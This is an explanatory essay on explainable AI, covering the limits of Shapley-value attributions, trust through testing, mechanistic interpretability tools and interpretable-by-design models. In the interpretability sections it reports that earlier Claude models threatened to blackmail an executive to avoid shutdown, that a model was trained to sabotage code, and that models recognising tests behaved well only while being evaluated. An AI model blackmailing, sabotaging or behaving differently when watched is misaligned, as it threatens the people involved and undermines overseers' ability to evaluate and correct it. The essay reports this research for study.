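A further difficulty is that most models can't run with a variable missing. The software has to fill the gap with values from elsewhere, and the choice of values affects the explanation. For example, a model might output 20 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, ignoring postcodes. Half the applicants have high incomes and live in the north of the city, while the rest have lower incomes and live in the south. If the software explains a high earner's score by filling gaps with values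 from all applicants, it credits income with the full 10 points above the average and postcode with nothing. If it fills gaps only from applicants who match her on the known variables, her postcode reveals her income, and the software credits each variable with 5 points, even though the model ignores postcodes.

Drawing values from all applicants describes the model better but can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Using only matching applicants stays closer to the data, though it can attribute influence to a variable the model ignores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the method, which differ mainly in how they fill in missing values.

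### How far these attributions can be trusted

People often want an explanation so they can predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can fail to do better than guessing at this. The result covers any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treats a variable separately whenever the model does. It applies to models flexible enough to take almost any shape near the case in question, including most neural networks of practical size.

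The trouble comes from comparing a case with a distant baseline. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to £50,000 and then slowly falls. An applicant who earns £60,000 may score well above the average applicant, who earns £25,000. Her income then receives a positive attribution, even though a pay rise would lower her score. An attribution of zero can be equally misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

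The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions work for simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help the applicant, the lender can vary her income in the data many times and record the model's outputs. These findings weaken the case for Molnar's all-purpose explanation tools, but they support judging black boxes by their behaviour.

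Other criticism comes from logic. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree with four input variables where the one with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. "Irrelevant" here means, roughly, that the variable isn't needed in any set of facts that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant variable can also have a Shapley value of zero. Both results concern exact Shapley values, so better estimates would not help. The papers prove that such cases exist but don't show how common they are, and a defender could answer that Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance in this sense.

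Tests on working systems have given mixed results. *FairFRESH* (2026) describes a system that recommends food to households by combining scores for factors such as taste and what is already in the pantry. The Shapley value of each component correlated strongly (0.76) with how much worse the recommendations became without it. However, the researchers removed components the same way the Shapley calculation does, and they acknowledge that this weakens the test.

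*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a harder test on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers altered the activity of each feature and compared the effect with its SHAP score. The scores weakly predicted which features mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test, but did not reliably predict whether a feature pushed the result up or down. In one version, the weights of a simple linear model predicted the direction much better (0.41).

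Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether explanations help people make better decisions. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from several datasets and decided whether each was risky. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few reasons in words, and some cases came without an explanation for comparison. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but the explanations made participants more confident. The usual technical measures, including faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear. The study used fairly simple models on tabular data, where these tools should work best. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a bad result for a bank that adds explanations to help its staff catch the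 model's mistakes.

### Trusting a model on its record

If explanations of black boxes are unreliable, people could rely on testing instead. The philosopher Alex John London argues for this in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody yet fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises doctors to avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, calls the comparison with drugs the best objection to its own view.

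London adds that theories of disease are often less reliable than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. He also thinks that choosing a less accurate model for the sake of an explanation puts patients at risk. If, hypothetically, a black box found 95 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable model found 90, a hospital that chose the interpretable model would miss five more. This argument applies only when hospitals must choose between accuracy and interpretability, and Rudin would deny that they usually must.

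*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan argues more generally that people usually want interpretability in order to do something else, such as justify a decision or prevent discrimination, and that they can often do this in other ways. A lender who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently can compare its decisions for matched applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with Gemma-3, though their study also showed that such a comparison can miss differences inside the model.

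Good test results may not be enough to justify trusting a black box. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even when they can't see how it works. But he wants evidence of reliability from technical performance, sound scientific practice and the judgement of a competent research community. He gives the example of a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because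 of his face. The test measured how well the network sorted those photographs, and we need outside knowledge to recognise that this is a poor reason to suspect anyone.

He concludes that understanding the network's internal workings wouldn't have justified its outputs either. That seems right, but understanding them might have helped explain the high score. For example, if the network had relied on something about how each set of photographs was taken, seeing this would have settled the matter faster than any argument about science.

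### Whether people face an easier standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decision-makers are often opaque too, and worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They think a machine should give the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and goals, but need not explain its internal structure. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

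In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that machines may be no more opaque than people, but denies that the two kinds of opacity are equally safe. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so even a judge who can't explain her decisions will tend to make familiar mistakes. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Human prejudice, for example, is at least predictable, whereas a model might discriminate in new ways and give plausible reasons that conceal it.

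This is a good reason to demand more evidence about machines than about people, but it doesn't show that the evidence must come from inside the machines. Machines are also easier to test, because a researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which she couldn't do with a judge.

### What tests leave out

A test shows how a model performs under the test's conditions. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade. The two critics also say that a model's performance can drop even between two hospitals in one city, while doctors generally expect a drug to have a similar effect outside its trial.

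Blackman and Veerapen reply that explaining individual outputs wouldn't solve this problem. If the developer describes the people in the training data, a doctor can instead compare her patient with them, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for differences that someone thought to record, such as age, but it probably wouldn't have exposed the lighting problem in advance. Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new places or prevents doctors and models from making good decisions together.

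Rare failures are hard to find by testing, even when conditions stay the same. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After it passes 3,000 tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A bank that used the model to sort 200,000 messages a day might then see 200 failures daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure.

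Some tests cannot be completed. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have, so its records can look excellent even if the model wrongly rejects thousands of good borrowers. When a model allocates scarce medical treatment, a good overall record may not satisfy a patient who is denied it. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure requires explanations in such cases.

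The comparison with drugs also depends on how strictly regulators test them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, so those that doctors prescribe without fully understanding have already passed strict screening. Each has a fixed composition and approved uses, and companies have usually compared it with a placebo or an existing treatment in randomised trials. Few credit scores, hiring tools or chatbots go through anything similar, and a company can replace the underlying model overnight. London's comparison could justify their use only if someone ran such trials and repeated them when the model changed.

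## The case that large networks can be understood after training

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network in the hope of finding what outside tests miss. They think people can learn to understand a network that is opaque today without replacing it or training it differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe this work as reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a finished network to the concepts and procedures it has learned.

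Chris Olah was one of the first to try systematically to understand trained networks. He started with vision networks at Google, moved to OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic. The early results were encouraging. Researchers found a neuron (a single unit of the network) that responded to cars, and could see that it combined signals from neurons that responded to wheels underneath with other visual evidence.

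### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the case for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One of his main worries is that a model could learn to deceive people and behave well whenever someone tested it, so its good behaviour would prove little. He compares such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you can't rely on it. He also hopes that looking inside models will help against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to reveal dangerous information. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

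Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models, which would probably detect a tendency to lie or seek power, among other faults. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise was easier than a real inspection because the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

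In the essay, Amodei says Anthropic wants to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast is more cautious, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He fears this may be too late, since he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

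Anthropic's recent public goals have been narrower. The 19 October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with deadlines, did not mention the 2027 target. The closest goal, with a deadline of 1 October 2026, was to use interpretability so that assessments of new models revealed more than behavioural tests could alone. *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records Anthropic's "moderate confidence" in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest of the assessments. The company also warned that interpretability work on a new model might not finish before the model's release.

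On 19 October, Anthropic retired this goal while it considered which goals were most effective. It reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. So the company uses these methods routinely, but it could include such evidence in every report and still be unable to detect most problems.

### Why one neuron responds to many unrelated things

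Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021 and found some neurons that each responded to a single word or concept, but most responded to an incoherent mixture. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

A layer with only two neurons might represent mortgages as (1, 0), with the first neuron fully active and the second inactive. It might represent tulips as (0, 1) and violins as (0.6, 0.8). Someone who studied only the first neuron would see it respond to mortgages and, less strongly, to violins, and would struggle to say what it was for.

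When concepts share neurons, different texts can produce the same activity. A text that involves mortgages at strength 0.6 and tulips at 0.8 produces exactly the same activity as a text about violins. But few texts involve both mortgages and tulips, so this rarely causes confusion. Superposition works well for language because each passage involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned. It also works better in larger layers, because the number of neuron combinations that barely interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of neurons. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

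### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A researcher who sees the activity (0.6, 0.8) can't tell from this alone that the network has a combination for violins. A sparse autoencoder can discover such combinations from many examples. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text, record the activity of one layer at each word and train the autoencoder on these records.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the recorded activity x into a long list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's combination of neurons and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to reduce

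‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real activity and the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. They also fix the length of each feature's combination, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the combinations huge.

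Suppose the autoencoder has learned all three combinations in our example and λ is 0.1. It could reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) perfectly either from mortgages at strength 0.6 and tulips at strength 0.8, for a penalty of 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.14, or from violins at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Training therefore favours the violin feature.

A strength of 0.95 lowers the total slightly further, to 0.0975, because the error rises to only 0.0025 while the penalty falls to 0.095. The penalty thus makes the autoencoder represent its features as weaker than they are. If λ were 2 or more, leaving every feature off would give the lowest total.

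Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having another AI system read them and suggest a label. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stands for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. If the model contains a billion concepts, these features cover about 3% of them.

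Researchers can also change a feature's strength and see what happens. When Anthropic's researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. The autoencoders used to find features have known faults, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including features that are never active and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

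### How transcoders link features into a computation

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers see which concepts are active in a layer, but not how the model gets from one concept to the next. For that they can use a transcoder, which also relies on a few active features at a time but learns to predict the output y of a block of neurons from the block's input. The first term of its loss is therefore ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. If the predictions are good enough, researchers can replace the block with the transcoder and follow a few features instead of thousands of neurons.

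In circuit tracing, researchers replace all such blocks with transcoders, run a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. For example, if a feature has strength 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. If the later feature receives 2 in total, three-quarters comes from the earlier one. The researchers keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

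The graph simplifies the model in two ways. The transcoders never predict perfectly, so researchers add error terms for what the transcoders miss. The method also doesn't explain attention, the operation that carries information from one word's position to another's. It copies the connections between positions from the original model without showing why attention made them.

### From Dallas to Austin

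Anthropic's researchers have traced what happens when someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Amodei's description, the question activates a feature for Dallas. A circuit for "located within" then activates a feature for Texas, a state named in neither the question nor the answer. The features for Texas and "capital" together activate a feature for Austin, and the model answers "Austin".

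Because the graph relies on transcoders, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The model might have learned a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin, with the Texas feature as a side effect. Researchers can test this by changing the Texas feature inside the original model without changing the question. If the feature were a side effect, the answer would stay the same. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the later steps must have used the state to find the capital.

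Researchers have also traced how a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, and how it uses the same concepts in different languages. But in 2025, Amodei said they had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected a model to contain.

### Concepts a model uses without writing them down

Tracing circuits by hand is slow. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a quicker way to see some of the concepts that Claude models use. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call these patterns verbalizable because the model can put them into words.

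Their tool is the Jacobian lens. If researchers change the activity in one layer very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activity, from which the model calculates a score for each possible next word. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the size of these effects. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activity in that layer at one word, and h_final is the final activity at the same word or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 texts, so that J_ℓ captures effects that a pattern usually has and not those that depend on one unusual context. To examine a new prompt, they multiply its activity by J_ℓ and apply the model's normal final step. This gives them a ranked list of words for every layer.

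The lists often contain the steps of a calculation. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it correctly answered 49. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, followed some layers later by 42, and only near the end by 49.

These lists could merely reflect a calculation that takes place elsewhere in the network, so the researchers also altered the model's activity directly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the spider pattern and the ant pattern in the activity, and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

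The researchers repeated this swap on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to the one that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the spider pattern worked only because it already contained a trace of the answer "8", the researchers compared these swaps with direct swaps of the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it works out the answer.

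Another experiment tested whether verbalizable patterns matter more than other patterns that carry the same information. The researchers found a pattern for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They split each pattern into a verbalizable part, which typically made up 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. Exchanging the verbalizable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while exchanging the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the verbalizable patterns, exchanging it succeeded in only 6% of trials.

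The method works less well for some concepts. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if all three calculations used the same pattern. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the exchange, and exchanges of number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may not pick up the right patterns for them.

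The researchers then removed the ten strongest verbalizable patterns at each word, across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well on multiple-choice questions as before, but under the heaviest removal it could answer almost no questions that required several steps. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate steps in its internal activity.

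The lens gives researchers access to only a small part of the network, though apparently an important one for multi-step reasoning. In a test with a Spanish text, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. About 25 verbalizable patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

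Gurnee and colleagues call this part a global workspace, after the neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Using the lens to look for misbehaviour

Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged, which nobody could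 have learned from its answers alone.

The researchers also found "fake" when a model read search results that contained a hidden attack, and in a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. The same word thus appeared when a model detected deception and when it was disposed to deceive. Someone who used the lens to monitor a model would need to know the context, and would probably have to intervene to find out what effect a pattern had.

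The findings also suggested a way to train models. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the patterns this training had added.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. The company has released code for the method, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This reproduction is a useful check on the method, but it can't confirm the results for Claude.

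### Complete understanding or practical results

People who want to look inside networks disagree about how much they need to understand. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they had given this up for work that directly helps make advanced AI safer. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

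Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with what ambitious research had achieved, including their own. They say most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as how large models act in complicated environments and write long chains of reasoning. They also think researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how small the reconstruction error was for a given number of active features. They reduced the error but couldn't tell how much the reduction mattered, and they learned much more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks.

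The team now chooses a safety aim and then a measurable task that stands in for it, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that learn to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity.

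His team's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing safety tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it. When they ran the tests again, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test. According to a summary of a talk by Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods.

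The example also shows why others want to understand more. The researchers had to suspect that the model recognised tests before they could look for the pattern. A developer who wants to detect most problems, as Amodei does, also needs to find those nobody has thought of, which tools for known problems may miss.

Others object to judging research by its immediate uses. One critic, replying to Nanda's post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their discoveries would change the world before making them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers who measure both understanding and practical results end up pursuing only the results. Another reply defended Nanda's approach, arguing that most progress comes from small improvements. Both sides can cite historical examples, so these analogies don't settle much.

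A better reason for ambition is that networks are unusually easy to study. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, points out that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that biologists aren't discouraged by systems that are far harder to study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and every unit's activity throughout training. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access. But the theory they expect would mostly describe averages and overall patterns of learning, and they doubt that anyone would benefit from a complete description.

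Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a formal definition of complete understanding in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Researchers would divide a network into parts and explain each part in enough detail to reconstruct what it does, within a margin of error chosen in advance. If several explanations met this standard, they would prefer the shortest. An explanation that only predicted the network's outputs would fail, because it could arrive at them by a different method. Researchers would still have to decide how much error to accept, and for a safety check that depends on what the explanation might miss within that margin.

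Nanda's team accepts that complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and doesn't want others to stop trying. Amodei says that every advance makes it easier to find problems, even if the full scan is never achieved. If very capable systems appear before 2030, developers will have to inspect them with partial tools, whether or not complete understanding is possible in the long run.

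## The case for building large models to be readable

Partial tools would reveal more if developers trained networks to be easier to inspect. Some researchers therefore constrain training so that people can understand at least part of the resulting network, while giving up as little scale as possible. The main reason, given by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so researchers who try to explain a network afterwards are looking for a structure that training never created.

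Unlike Rudin's rule lists, these models can handle text and images. But only part of each model is interpretable, so users have to know which part they can follow and which they have to take on trust.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, each neuron is connected to many others, so the network can spread one concept over many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to prevent this. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models.

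The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

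The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention operation uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If two opening brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 after ten word fragments and 0.02 after a hundred. The researchers used this account to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence for the account than a plausible description of the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

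The researchers studied three circuits by hand, and each took one person about a day, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights seem to have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern chips multiply complete grids of numbers very efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros. If costs rose in proportion to computation, a training run that now costs £1 million would cost between £100 million and £1 billion.

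A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They would rather use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each layer between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

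### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a stage at which a network must express its input as a set of named concepts before it predicts anything. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first estimate how likely the image is to show bone spurs or a narrowed joint, then calculate the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct the estimate, and the network will recalculate the grade.

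But someone has to label the training examples with concepts. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that this takes a lot of expert work and that labels from language models are uncertain. A bottleneck can also discard information that its concepts don't cover, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). These problems are worse for language, which involves far more concepts than knees do. *From Found to Designed* (2026) says researchers have only recently begun to build language models around concepts.

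The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights built by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in several blanks at a time rather than strictly one word after another. The developers first used software to compile a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as politics to styles such as sarcasm. They also used software to label about 11 billion passages with these concepts. In a small blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50.

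Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, a concept module replaces the transformer's internal activity with a sum of three parts, and the score for each possible word y is

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

Here k is the part from named concepts, u is the part from unnamed concepts the model learns on its own, and ε (epsilon) is the remainder. W_y is a list of numbers representing the word y, and the dots mean that the model multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. Each concept contributes its strength times a fixed effect on the word.

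Suppose the model is scoring the word "ballot". The named concept "state elections" has a strength of 0.9 and an effect of 4, so it contributes 3.6. If unnamed concepts contribute 1.1 and the remainder 0.3, the total is 5.0. Removing "state elections" at this stage would lower the score to exactly 1.4. Shapley values also add up to a model's output, but here the model computes the score by adding these contributions, so nobody has to estimate them.

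Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and the model has far more unnamed ones. A hypothetical split of 10% from named concepts, 77.6% from unnamed concepts and 12.4% from the remainder would give the same figure, even though people could read only a tenth of the total. The concept module also holds only about 4% of the model's weights. The transformer, which is still a black box, calculates how strongly to activate "state elections". The developers don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

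### Comparing a case with stored examples

Prototype networks, like the one from Rudin's laboratory that recognised a sparrow by its head and throat, rely on examples instead of named concepts. The network stores small parts of training pictures, called prototypes. An ordinary vision network turns each part of a new picture into a list of numbers, and the prototype network measures how close each list is to each prototype. It multiplies the best match for each prototype by a weight and adds up the results for each species. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a sparrow prototype with a weight of 5, and its throat has a similarity of 0.6 to another with a weight of 4, the score for sparrow is 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.9. The network chooses the species with the highest score.

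A birdwatcher can judge whether the matched parts look alike, but she can't see why the vision network matched them. It might have responded to a similar blur in both photographs and not to the plumage. These networks also have only millions of weights, while language models have billions, so the accuracy Rudin reported for them is weak evidence about larger systems.

The same idea works on tabular data. A tabular foundation model is a network that developers train once, often on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last stage of such a model with a weighted average of past outcomes:

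prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is 1 if a past borrower repaid and 0 if not. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for borrowers the model treats as more similar to the applicant. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third defaulted, the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 80%.

A loan officer could check three past cases but not 5,000, so the researchers calculate an effective number of cases, which is high when the weight is spread across many cases. It is 2.8 in this example and would be 5,000 if 5,000 borrowers had equal weights. Analysts can adjust the model to concentrate the weight on fewer cases, though this may make it less accurate. Miftachov and colleagues found that their models performed about as well as other tabular foundation models on 55 standard datasets. But as with the sparrow, the user can see which cases the model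 treats as similar, not why it does so.

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. These passages are weaker evidence than a prototype or a weighted case, because they play no part in calculating the output. Madsen and colleagues say that the retrieval measures similarity, not causation.

### Black boxes that help to build interpretable models

A black box can also help people find an interpretable model, which they can then use without the black box. Generalized additive models treat each input variable separately, so they miss effects that depend on a combination of variables unless that combination is added to the model. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys. With nine input variables, there are 36 possible pairs and 84 possible triples, and a model that included all of them would be hard to read.

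Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a tabular foundation model to choose which combinations of features to include in a generalized additive model. They fit the foundation model to the data and apply a post-hoc explanation method to find the combinations that affect its predictions. They then add up to eight of the combinations that appear most often to the additive model. On 79 small datasets, the resulting models ranked better on average than models that chose combinations with either of two established methods. The foundation model itself still predicted better on a set of regression problems.

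Using post-hoc explanations this way avoids the usual objection to them. If the explanation method picks the wrong combination, the final model may be less accurate, but its curves still show exactly how it reaches its predictions. But the results come only from datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and ten input variables. Some of the chosen combinations also involve three variables, which makes them much harder to plot than combinations of one or two.

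A language model can play a similar role by writing a short program. A lender could describe its data, ask for a ten-line scoring program, test the program on past loans and ask for improvements. Once the lender adopts a version, anyone who reads code can check how it makes decisions, even if nobody knows how the language model came up with it. But the program must stay short, and it can't call the language model while it runs, because a line that asked the model to rate an applicant's covering letter, for example, would be a black box. The lender should also test the final version on loans it hasn't used in earlier tests, because the best of hundreds of versions may have scored well by luck.

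Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, first fit one linear rule to the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model again to find similar past cases, fit a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on those cases, and add the two rules together. Suppose the first rule lowers a loan applicant's score by 0.02 for every £1,000 of debt, and the second rule lowers it by another 0.01. If she owes £5,000 more than average, the extra debt lowers her score by 5 × 0.03 = 0.15.

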